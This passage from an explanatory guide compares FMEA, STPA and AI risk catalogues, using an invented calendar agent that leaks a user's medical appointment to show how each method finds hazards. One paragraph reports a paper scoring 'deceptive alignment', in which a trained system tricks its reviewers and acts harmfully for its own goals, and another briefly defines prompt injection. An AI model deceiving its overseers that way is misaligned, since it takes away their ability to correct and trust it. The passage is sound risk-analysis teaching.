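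The scoring probably encourages this too, because a new check improves the detectability score whether or not anyone has time to do it properly. Suppose the office makes users approve every email and lowers the leak's detectability score from 7 to 4, so the RPN falls from 189 to 108. If the office instead hides unrelated events from the model, as Doshi and colleagues suggested, occurrence might fall from 3 to 1 and the RPN from 189 to 63. These numbers are invented too, but the second change also still works when the user is busy, an advantage the RPN doesn't capture.

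### How AI auditors took it up

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues (2020) included FMEA in a proposed procedure for companies to audit their own AI products before release. To their knowledge, nobody had yet used FMEA to examine the ethical risks of AI products in large-scale use. Auditors would begin the FMEA before testing, drawing on known problems with similar models and interviews with the developers. They would use it to choose the tests, then update it with the results.

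The paper's worked example is a smile detector for an invented client, whose photo booths take a picture when the customer smiles. The analysis finds that failures would mostly affect particular people and in effect exclude them from using the booth, even though the stakes seem low because the worst outcome is an unhappy customer. Those affected include some autistic people, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and anyone who wants a serious photo. The training data may be another cause of failures, because about 78 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.

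Raji and colleagues suggest retraining the detector on more varied faces. They also suggest changing the booth, so that the smile trigger is off by default and customers choose on the screen whether to use it. The change to the booth would help even if the detector never improved. The radiotherapy studies rarely proposed this kind of redesign.

Because the client is invented, the example shows how to do the audit but not whether it would find problems that a company would otherwise miss. The estimates of likelihood are also doubtful, because the auditors would base them on how often failures occur in adversarial tests, which testers design to provoke failures. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would encounter it.

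More recently, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extended FMEA to AI agents with a table of 12 failure modes and their typical causes, warning signs and controls. For example, "unsafe actions" can result from ambiguous instructions, excessive permissions or a mistaken target, and the controls include an independent gate that checks each action. But the table is a risk catalogue in the format of an FMEA. It has no scores and no column for effects, which would be hard to fill in without knowing what the agent does and for whom.

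A generic table can still be useful. Carmakers keep "baseline" FMEAs, which record lessons from earlier products and give a new team a starting point. Barsalou says the team should adapt the old ratings to the new product rather than copy them. The entry on corrupted memory in Pan and colleagues' table could prompt the calendar team to ask whether its agent keeps notes between sessions, and who can write to them.

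*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the format to a method of training AI systems on human feedback. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment", the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions to achieve its own goals. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as "low but non-zero" and detection as extremely low, and concludes that the extreme score justifies significant investment in further work. The investment may be justified, but the score adds little to the argument because "low but non-zero" covers both one in a hundred and one in a billion. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the severity and detection ratings.

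### Does FMEA suit systems that don't wear out?

Khlaaf argues that AI assessors should not have borrowed FMEA. She considers it a hardware technique, made for parts that fail at random and whose average lifetimes engineers have measured, whereas software failures are systematic. Her example is a program in which two threads wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Average lifetimes do not help engineers find such an error, and only a design change will remove it.

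She also considers FMEA one of the methods that miss failures of the whole system because they examine one component at a time. In her view, machine learning makes both problems worse because designers determine how a model learns but not what it learns. She would keep FMEA for hardware components, as one part of a wider assessment.

Khlaaf's point about failure rates applies mainly to the component version of FMEA. Human error is a listed cause of nine of the ten failure modes with the highest RPNs in the British radiotherapy study, and nobody has failure-rate data for oncologists, so the team used judgement instead. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists FMEA among ways to manage risk without probabilities. Khlaaf says that "software FMEA" usually refers to low-level programmable devices, but the radiotherapy review includes a study that applied FMEA to a department's own software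 tool. The calendar table would be useful even without its occurrence column, because it would still connect each failure to a cause, an effect and a place to intervene.

Her objection does hold for the occurrence score. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents seldom include how much people used the system, so a count of incidents can't be turned into a rate. How often a systematic failure occurs also depends on how often its trigger occurs. Suppose that one in 50 of the agent's emails follows a clash with a private event, and that the model mentions the private event in one in 20 of those. The overall rate is 1/50 × 1/20, or one email in 1,000, as in the earlier example. For a user with frequent hospital visits, half the emails might follow such a clash, and the rate would be 1/2 × 1/20, or one in 40. A single occurrence score for the whole office would badly understate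 the risk to this user, who also has the most to lose.

It is better to record what triggers a failure and score the failure separately for the people who encounter it most often. If a team has no evidence about a model's error rate, it can use the device makers' worst-case assumption and set occurrence to 10. The missed treatment then scores 9 × 10 × 5 = 450 and the wrong room 3 × 10 × 5 = 150, which at least ranks the more serious failure first.

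Khlaaf's objection about whole systems is harder to answer. Barsalou is sympathetic to FMEA but lists as a weakness that it does not consider failures caused by several events together. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed. A careful process FMEA might still catch this, because "retrieves an outdated procedure" is a natural failure mode to list for the retrieval step.

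Failure mode and effects analysis would be less likely to catch two calendar agents that undo each other's work. Suppose the user's agent moves a meeting to Thursday to protect a medical appointment. Bob's agent finds that Thursday clashes with his daughter's school play and moves the meeting back, and the first agent moves it again. Both agents read the calendars correctly, choose sensible times and send accurate emails, so a team checking the steps of either one would find no failure to record. The hazard comes from two agents having authority over the same meeting, the kind of problem that System-Theoretic Process Analysis is used to find.

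## System-Theoretic Process Analysis of who controls what

When two calendar agents keep moving the same meeting, neither has a faulty part or step to repair. An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for the cause in how the agents share control of the meeting. The analyst models who or what gives commands to whom, then asks when each command would lead to a hazard. The *STPA Handbook* sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and write loss scenarios that explain how those actions could happen.

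### Accidents in which every part works

In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed unusually softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and its switches did not register weight on the wheels. The thrust reversers could not open without that signal. The pilots expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed. There is no good answer, because the reversers stayed shut when their conditions for opening were not met, and the pilots' action would have made sense with the reversers open.

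They also describe a test in which a navy pilot followed the test plan by aiming at the aircraft ahead and trying to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a better-placed missile instead, which was live. Its designers had intended it to make such substitutions, but apparently nobody at the test knew this.

According to Leveson and Thomas, older methods divide a system into parts or events and assume that each part behaves the same alone as it does with the others. That assumption is accurate enough for many electromechanical systems, but not for the two calendar agents, whose loop appears only when both are running. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. They are describing their own method, so an independent controlled comparison would be better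 evidence.

STPA describes accidents in terms of control loops. Thomas (2018), in *STPA intro*, explains that a controller gives commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and gets feedback from it. The controller has a process model (its beliefs about the state of the process) and a control algorithm that chooses actions based on those beliefs. The Tupolev's pilots chose an action that suited their belief that the reversers would open, but that belief was wrong.

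Missing feedback can cause damage that seems to have another cause. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. The simulator did not show the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas recommend adding the dip rather than buying stronger pedals or blaming the pilots.

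### Losses and hazards

STPA calls harms "losses", and the office can take them from the list in its system description. For example, private information might reach someone who should not have it (L-1), the user might miss a treatment or another important commitment (L-2), or attendees might waste time or miss a meeting (L-3). The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to each loss.

| Hazard | Possible losses | Example |
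|---|---|---|
| H-1: An outgoing email contains details of an event that does not involve the recipient | L-1 | Bob reads the title of the medical appointment |
| H-2: The calendar shows a different time from the one the participants expect | L-2, L-3 | The calendar says 3 pm, but the clinic expects the patient at noon |
| H-3: An event is at a time that defeats its purpose | L-2, L-3 | The reminder to take a 1 pm tablet appears at 4 pm |
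| H-4: A shared meeting has no settled time | L-3 | Two agents keep moving it |

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, because a longer list is hard to review and check for gaps. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard. For example, "The agent sends an unsafe email" doesn't specify what makes the email unsafe.

The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, so H-1 becomes "emails must leave out details of events that do not involve the recipient". The analyst can also add a constraint on what must happen once the hazard has occurred, such as requiring that the user find out about an H-1 disclosure in time to respond. The agent's description includes no way to notify the user, so the analyst has already found a gap.

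### The agent's control structure

Doshi and colleagues go from losses to risky behaviour without describing a control structure. The table below supplies one for the invented office.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The agent's permissions | Grants tools, sets rules for their use | Complaints, occasional reviews |
| User | The agent | Adds events, approves or rejects a new time | The proposed time, the calendar |
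| Agent | The calendar | Updates an event | The list of events |
| Agent | What attendees know about the meeting | Sends an email | The email tool's report that it sent the message |
| Bob's agent | The same shared meeting | Updates the event | Its own view of Bob's calendar |

The last column is the most useful because it shows that none of the agent's three tools reads email, although the agent is supposed to negotiate by email. The agent can ask Bob whether 3 pm suits him but has no obvious way to learn that it does not. Bob's answer may reach the agent through the calendar if he declines the invitation. Someone has to check this, because otherwise the agent may treat silence as agreement. The functional and step-by-step analyses could also have found this problem, but it was easier to miss there because they had no column that the analyst would have had to leave blank.

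The feedback the user receives is also incomplete, because the agent shows the new time but not the email. Reminding users to read carefully would therefore not stop the leak.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) gives a test for gaps like these, taken from W. R. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. The calendar agent fails the last condition because it can't observe what happens after it sends an email.

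All of this depends on how the analyst draws the structure. If they leave out Bob's agent, H-4 has no obvious cause. Even the direction of control can be debatable. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses a system that warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. The warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but the system controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to act on it. The software is the same either way, but a hospital that requires action needs to ask what happens when the warning is wrong and the doctor knows it.

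Some relationships do not fit a control loop. For example, Bob and the user might agree on a time without either giving a command. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the framing loses some of the detail of shared decisions and social influence. A team can reduce the problem by asking the people in the diagram, including Bob, to correct it, since the office manager's idea of how meetings are moved is probably simpler than what happens in practice.

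### Unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when doing so leads to a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analyst checks every control action for all four. The table shows this analysis for two of the agent's control actions.

| How the action is unsafe | Send email | Update event |
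|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent moves a meeting and does not tell an attendee who expects the old time (H-2) | The agent agrees a new time with the attendees and leaves the old one in the calendar (H-2) |
| Given when it leads to a hazard | The agent sends Bob the title of an event that he is not attending (H-1) | The agent moves an appointment that the clinic still expects at noon (H-2) |
| Wrong time or order | The agent announces a new time before the user approves it, and the user then says no (H-2) | The agent moves a meeting after an attendee has set off for it (H-2) |
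| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent notifies three of five attendees and stops (H-2) | The agent keeps moving a meeting that another agent keeps moving back (H-4) |

The duration prompt is awkward to apply to software, because it suits continuous actions such as braking, and sending an email takes an instant. The entries in the last row therefore treat a round of notifications, or a series of moves, as a single action. This reveals the loop between the two agents, which the step-by-step analysis was likely to miss.

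Rismani, Dobbe and Moon list five things that each entry should state: the controller, the control action, how it is unsafe, the context, and the hazard. People tend to give too little context. For example, "The agent sends the appointment's title" is unsafe when the recipient is not attending the appointment, but the user might want the title in a reminder to themselves.

Contexts also make the method laborious. For a scheduling tool with two control actions, the four prompts give only eight questions. But if the analyst distinguishes three kinds of recipient (attendees, other colleagues and outsiders), private from shared events, and approved from unapproved changes, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts and 8 × 12 = 96 questions. A product with 50 control actions would have 200 questions even without contexts.

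Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract control structure and adding detail in later rounds. The office could first treat "change a meeting and tell people" as one action, and split it only if the analysis suggests it could lead to a serious loss. This saves a lot of work, though a team could stop too early and miss a hazard that shows up only in the detail.

### How the appointment gets out

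For each unsafe control action, the designer also needs to know why the agent would take it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe four kinds of scenario to look for. The controller may behave wrongly, it may get wrong feedback or none, its command may never arrive, or the controlled process may respond wrongly.

An outage at Google in 2021 illustrates the method. An automatic program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its allowance. The calculation of each service's usage was complicated, and it produced a figure that was too low for one critical service, so the program calculated a new quota far below what the service was using. As a precaution, Google's system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody received a notice that it was pending. The reduction caused a significant outage when it took effect. The engineers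 had put a lot of effort into the rule for adjusting quotas and much less into the information that the rule relied on.

The disclosure of the appointment has a similar structure. To find the conflict with Bob's meeting, the agent lists every event, which puts the appointment's title into the model's input. Once the user has agreed to 3 pm, the model writes to Bob and explains why the meeting has to move. The model has no information about who is allowed to know about the appointment, and the email tool accepts any text for any address. The user does not see the email before the agent sends it.

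This scenario involves no attacker, so a team that looked only for attacks would miss it. The designer could hide unrelated events, have the user confirm the email, or make the email tool check each recipient against the event's attendees.

In this scenario, the meeting never settles because each agent receives the new time but not the reason for it. Bob's agent has no information about the medical appointment, and the user's agent has none about the school play. Sharing the reasons would fix their process models but would also leak private information. A safer rule would let only the organiser's agent move a meeting and have any other agent ask a person.

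STPA produces scenarios but does not estimate how likely they are. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to. This ranks a disclosed diagnosis above a wasted afternoon, but it cannot distinguish a leak that happens every week from one that may never happen. A provider that has to estimate risks under Article 9 of the EU AI Act therefore needs another source for likelihoods. The team can still use the scenario to decide what to count, starting with the emails that follow a clash with a private event.

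### From a hazard to a rule that software can enforce

Doshi and colleagues take the analysis further than most, because they want guarantees about what the agent can do. They require that notification emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and that the agent promptly notify all other attendees of every change. A team can put both requirements in the model's instructions, but nobody can prove that a language model will follow them, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite each requirement as a rule that an ordinary program can check.

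The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data flow. An event's details must be withheld from anyone who is not attending it, and information derived from private information is at least as private. The user can confirm or change a privacy label. Each email must exclude whatever is private from its recipient. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so the email to him cannot include its title. It also cannot say "moved for medical reasons", because that phrase is derived from private information.

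The notification requirement becomes a rule that the agent's next step after each change to an event must be to send one email to every attendee.

Doshi and colleagues then sort actions into four tiers.

| Tier | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data may not flow into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | The agent emails each attendee once after every change |
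| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The first notification after a change needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

A separate program would intercept each tool call and check it before it runs, so the model's text could not override the rules. The program could use the proposed labels on tools and data to block private data from any tool that writes to the outside world, and to ask the user when a label is "unsure".

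The rules need to be written carefully because they can contradict each other. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all emails after the agent has listed the events. But the agent probably has to list the events to find the conflict, and it would then be unable to send the notification that the ordering rule requires. Their more flexible option, hiding unrelated events before the model writes, avoids this problem. If the program strictly applies the clause about derived information, Bob also could not receive the new time, because the agent chose 3 pm based on the private appointment. The user's approval of the new time would have to count as permission to share it.

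Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for building logical models of systems. Their model represents the tools, the messages, the labels and the steps of a run. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that should not have it, then had Alloy's analyser search every possible run up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found runs in which private data ended up in an external email, but it found no leaks once the rules and required confirmations were added. The rules still allowed useful runs, including one in which the agent reschedules an event and emails the participants.

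The check demonstrates feasibility only on a formal model. It involved no working agent, language model or user, and Doshi and colleagues list the program that would intercept tool calls as future work. The guarantee covers runs up to the chosen length and assumes that the labels are right. If a tool labelled a private note as public, the rule would let the note through.

It also covers only the hazards that someone turned into rules. Neither rule would stop the agent from moving the medical appointment. The calendar may not list the clinic as an attendee, and then the agent could satisfy the ordering rule without telling the clinic. The unsafe control actions for "update event" supply the missing rule that the user must confirm any change to an event that the agent cannot rearrange with the other party.

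### What practitioners thought, and what it costs

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They introduced FMEA using a car tyre as the example and STPA using a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes, and about ten minutes of discussion followed. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering and only two were engineers, so the study captures first impressions of both methods.

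The participants thought both methods would give their work more structure. They noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system, and many liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and what they value. One research scientist described not knowing whether a future risk was 10 or 90 per cent likely. STPA doesn't require an estimate of likelihood, which may be a relief to someone in that position.

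The practitioners interviewed also had doubts about STPA. Some did not know where to stop drawing the control structure, or how to represent ecological harm in it. A research scientist said that people want to know that X causes Y and Y causes Z, and to fix one of those points, when they should look at all the connections. A product manager thought that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use either method. The interviews left too little time for proper feedback on loss scenarios, so they show little about how practitioners would cope with this step, which may be the hardest.

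Participants wanted evidence of STPA's results before they tried it. Google has used STPA since 2020, according to slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who keep large computer systems running. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of some of the company's most complex systems took weeks of engineers' time each and found hundreds of scenarios that could have led to outages. They say Google fixed problems with both quick patches and planned redesigns. In an article on teaching the method, Google also reports that it is getting better at finding problems before they cause an outage.

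These are the company's own claims, and they are hard to check. Many scenarios that engineers find and fix would never have happened, so they can't all be counted as prevented outages. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say how many of the scenarios an ordinary design review would have found, or whether the analysis of the quota program came before its outage. The quota case is therefore better evidence that STPA can explain an accident than that it can predict one.

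A smaller analysis can take little staff time. The slides for *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describe an analysis of a programme that collects and adapts training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over roughly four months, which took about 50 hours of staff time in total. The slides describe the result as accurate but not exhaustive. The British radiotherapy team spent about 30 hours on its FMEA, which suggests that STPA need not take far more time, although the two systems have little in common. An office could reasonably spend 50 hours analysing an agent that reads everyone's calendar, but it would have trouble justifying that for a tool that only suggests meeting titles.

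### A robot that holds patients for an X-ray

Engineers can also combine STPA with another method, as Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) did in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. They studied MammoBot, a two-armed robotic prototype that supports patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions that breast screening requires. Radiographers cannot hold these patients because of the radiation.

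The team first drew the procedure as a flow chart of eight main steps, with help from radiographers, engineers and people with experience of spinal injury. They then applied SHARD, a guide-word method for computer-based systems. For each step, they considered whether the system might omit it, do it without a reason, do it early or late, or use a wrong value. After that, they used STPA to examine what the radiographer and patient might do.

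Using SHARD, the team found mostly technical and procedural problems, such as an arm that starts to move before the system has confirmed the patient's posture, or a wrong X-ray exposure setting. Using STPA, they found that the radiographer might approve a planned movement without reviewing its safety margins, and that the patient might not mention pain or might move before the robot has returned to its resting position. The team also listed seven errors that could occur at any step, including trusting the automation too much.

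The findings changed all 19 of the original requirements and added eight. The researchers recorded which method had prompted each change.

| Source of the change | Revised requirements | New requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD only | 10 | 3 |
| STPA only | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 2 |

These counts do not show that SHARD is the better method, because the team used STPA only for human actions and deliberately did not repeat the technical faults that SHARD had already found. The content of the changes is more informative. For example, one requirement that came only from STPA is that the system must always show whether it or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next step. An analysis using guide words about early and late steps could easily miss this, because each step might happen on time while each side waits for the other, or while both act as if they are in charge.

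Both methods contributed to the rule that the X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. This rule is stronger than an instruction to be careful because it does not rely on anyone's timing. But the analysis used expert judgement and a model of the procedure, and did not involve patients in a clinic. Stefanakos and colleagues treat the requirements as something to be tested later, not as proof of safety.

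### Applying STPA to how AI gets built

The calendar analysis starts with a finished agent, but some causes of harm arise earlier. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the development of AI systems as well as their use. They studied the sepsis warning, a system that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control structures for each case and used the experience to write PHASE, a guide for people without training in system safety.

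When the control structure includes development teams, their design decisions are treated as control actions. For the sepsis system, one unsafe control action is the data team choosing variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. A model trained on them could look accurate and still be useless, because it is meant to warn before any doctor suspects infection.

For the text-to-image case, the researchers interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, including developers and artists. In their control structure, a responsible-AI analyst gives safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientist preparing the training data. The data scientist gives the analyst no feedback, so the analyst cannot tell whether the data meet the requirements. In one loss scenario, the analyst has no time to review the data before the launch. A test of the finished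 safety filter might show that it lets harmful images through, but not that the missed review was the reason.

Not all of the results follow the handbook. One hazard for the sepsis system is that the model does not meet its performance requirements. Leveson and Thomas warn against defining hazards this way because the analyst then assumes the requirements are right. A model could meet its accuracy target and still miss the sickest babies, and an analyst who started from that hazard might not look for this failure.

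The three cases show that the method's concepts fit quite different kinds of AI, but not that the analyses prevented any harm. One researcher did most of the work, colleagues and outside experts checked it, and four graduate students tried a draft of the guide. Rismani and colleagues warn that a poor analysis could give false assurance or be used to justify an unsafe design.

Rismani and colleagues changed little in the method itself, but they needed help with its first step, choosing the losses. Traditional losses such as death and damaged property would have left out most of what could go wrong for the artists, including a loss of creativity or diversity in their work. They concluded that analysts should choose losses by drawing on existing taxonomies of AI harms, regulations, and research involving the people affected. An analyst may therefore want a catalogue before drawing the first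 control loop.

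## Using a risk catalogue without letting it replace the analysis

A catalogue can help at the start of an analysis, as Rismani and colleagues found when they had to choose losses for artists, and at the end, when a team checks for anything it has overlooked. How much it helps depends on what it lists, and lists of "AI risks" contain quite different things.

### What the catalogues list

Some catalogues list harms, or areas where AI can do harm. The AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, has headings such as misinformation and privacy. NIST AI 600-1, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in July 2024, covers generative AI and lists data privacy as one of its areas.

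Other catalogues group risks by cause. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these, including IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which sorts risks by where they originate, such as the training data, the model's output or its use as an agent.

An assessor can look up attacks in two lists from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. One covers applications built on language models and the other covers agents. A well-known entry is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads. Other lists cover model behaviours. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests models against a set of "hazard categories" such as hate and violent crimes. These are mostly kinds of harmful response, so they are not hazards in the sense used here.

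The choice of catalogue affects what an assessor notices. The leaked appointment involved no attacker, so it fits in a list of harms but not in a list of attacks. A malicious invitation is easy to spot with a list of attacks, but a list of harms covers it only under "privacy", which the team has probably ticked already. Assessing an agent that reads text from outsiders therefore requires at least one list of each kind.

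### Building the MIT repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) takes its risk categories from documents that had already classified AI risks. The original search found 17,288 articles. The researchers used software to judge relevance and stopped screening after 7,945, when the rest seemed unlikely to add anything. They assessed 91 articles in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

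The March 2026 version draws on 74 documents, which yielded 1,725 risk categories and subcategories. This figure counts entries rather than distinct risks, since the same risk can appear in several documents. Some entries hardly describe a risk. The team discarded 87, including one that read "Governance - Regulation" and did not explain the danger.

One of the repository's two classifications, the "causal taxonomy", records who or what caused the risk (a human, an AI system or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The leaked appointment would count as unintentional, post-deployment and, since the agent wrote the email, caused by AI. The medication reminder that the agent moved to 4 pm would get the same classification. An engineer would fix these two problems in different ways, so the taxonomy does not identify the causes an engineer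 needs to know. It is more useful for searching the database, for example to find every risk that arises before deployment.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme simplifies, because many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together. They put 21 per cent of the coded risks under "other", either because the source was ambiguous or because it combined the two.

The "domain taxonomy" sorts risks by their effects into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The privacy subdomain includes "unexpected or unauthorized sharing of data" as well as memorised training data, so it fits the leaked appointment better than the narrower "Information Hazards" entry did.

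Pooling many frameworks has a clear advantage over choosing one. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks, or about five of the 74, mention risks from several AI agents interacting. An assessor who picked a single framework at random would probably not have been prompted to consider two agents that keep moving the same meeting. But the repository cannot include a risk that no framework mentions, and 27 of the documents do not define the type of AI they cover.

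### The case for a shared list

Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to people's freedom from government surveillance. Two teams could both report that they had "assessed privacy" after doing different work. *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016) describes group interviews with 20 experts in air traffic management, who considered agreed terms especially important when presenting results to customers and regulators.

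Shared headings also make systems easier to compare. Suppose an office is choosing between two calendar agents and asks both suppliers to report under the same 24 subdomains. If one supplier marks multi-agent risks "not applicable" and the other describes a rule for settling conflicts between agents, the office can ask the first supplier why such conflicts wouldn't arise with its agent.

A team can also use a catalogue to find harms outside its experience. Engineers who have never dealt with fraud may not think of it, and a team that works in only one language may not consider how the system performs in others.

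Finally, cases that fall under the same catalogue entry can end up with the same test. In an example for the auditing company Eticas, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) divides personal data leakage into mechanisms, including memorisation, where a model repeats personal data from its training, and disclosure, where it reveals data that somebody entered while using it.

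For disclosure, Eticas's auditors use published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed no email addresses when its prompt contained no example of a leak, but it revealed them in 51 per cent of trials with one example and 84 per cent with three. The auditors grade the worst result, because an average would hide how quickly the protection weakens as examples are added. They also list the leakage of data between customers, which they have no test for yet, so that readers can see the gap. But Eticas keeps the calibration of most of its other tests private, so outsiders can't check whether it is as good as the published one.

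### What a list leaves out

Khlaaf objects that general lists of harms don't show how a harm arises in a particular system, how likely it is there, or how to look for it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make a similar complaint from an auditor's perspective: a taxonomy that nobody can turn into tests only defines terms. Their own example partly answers Khlaaf's point about how to look for a harm, but does less to show how the harm arises in a particular system or how likely it is there.

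In the GPT-4 test, the model has to avoid revealing an email address. The calendar agent has to explain to Bob why a meeting is moving, and it can see the real reason. A model could pass the test when given no examples and still mention the appointment to Bob, because the agent's task calls for an explanation. An assessor has to look at the task to identify that risk.

The thresholds have the same problem. In the Eticas scheme, disclosure gets the highest severity rating when the model leaks in 60 per cent of trials. In the invented office, only one of 1,000 emails contained a leak, yet that meant a medical detail went out about every two years. Galdon Clavell and colleagues allow a higher rating after even a single leak in regulated settings, but somebody who knows the setting has to decide when to apply the higher rating.

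A defender of catalogues could fairly reply that they were never meant to do this analysis. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the project's website, describes the repository as an overview, a common frame of reference and a resource for developing audits. Khlaaf's objection would then apply only to people who treat the list as the audit. The documents that developers publish with their models offer some evidence of how often this happens.

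### Copied risk sections on Hugging Face

Developers who share a model on the website Hugging Face can describe it in a "model card", which may include a section on risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such a section in 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent.

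Of these sections, 96 per cent were exact duplicates. After the researchers kept one card for each distinct text, only 2,672 cards remained, about 0.6 per cent of the total. Risk reporting had been slightly better in 2022, when 17 per cent of cards had a risk section and the sections with original text were longer.

In 52,983 cases, the duplicated section contained only the default template, which asks the developer to fill in the risks. These duplicates show that developers left the form blank, not that they copied one another's lists of risks. After removing these cards and others without real content, Rao and colleagues had 9,668 cards that mentioned any risk. Roughly 7,000 of those repeated text from another card, which is a better measure of copying.

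Some of that copying may be sensible. Many models on the site are adapted from a well-known model, and Rao and colleagues suspect that their developers reuse the original risk section. A model adapted to write calendar emails inherits the original's tendency to make things up, but it may also cause harm in a new way that the copied section cannot cover. Even original sections were often vague, with entries such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". Others were more useful and named specific weaknesses, such as a particular dialect or type of damaged image that the model handled badly.

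The study shows that a heading called "risks" does not make people analyse risks, and that people reuse text when it is easy to reuse. It can't show how companies assess the systems they deploy, because a model card describes a model, often before anyone has decided what to use it for. A company that built a calendar agent on one of these models might have a thorough hazard analysis in its own files or none at all, and the researchers could not have known which. The study also did not test whether models with copied sections cause more harm than others.

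### Comparing the lists with incidents

Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with an earlier version of the MIT repository, which had 967 entries, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. Developers mostly wrote about bias and toxic content (44 per cent of mentions) and technical limitations (37 per cent). The same two categories accounted for 27 and 24 per cent of the incidents. The table gives the other categories.

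| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The most striking gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of the incidents, including deepfake videos that cheated immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. A developer might describe the relevant risk only as "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to a scam, a political forgery or no harm at all. Rao and colleagues recommend that developers use risk taxonomies as "cheatsheets", and the table supports this advice, because a team that relied on its own ideas could easily leave misuse out.

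They also conclude that researchers overlook malicious use, which seems too strong when the figures are 17 and 22 per cent. The developers' figures are also doubtful because the comparison uses all 37,401 mentions, including duplicates, so a paragraph that appears on 1,000 cards counts 1,000 times. GPT-4o did most of the sorting. It agreed with human coders on more than 80 per cent of the samples they checked, but some entries fit several categories equally well.

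The incident column is also biased towards harms that are easy to report. Journalists can report a deepfake scam the day after it happens, but a slow decline in the quality of people's jobs may never be recorded as an incident. Like other incident counts, the 22 per cent figure for malicious use is almost useless for estimating how often someone will misuse a particular calendar agent.

### Threat lists in air traffic management

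None of this shows whether a catalogue improves an analysis. Two small experiments in 2014 came closer to testing that, although they concerned security threats, not AI. An instructor first trained the participants in a risk assessment method. They then had to find threats to a remote control tower, where staff watch an airport through cameras and other sensors, and propose protective measures. Independent industry experts scored the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

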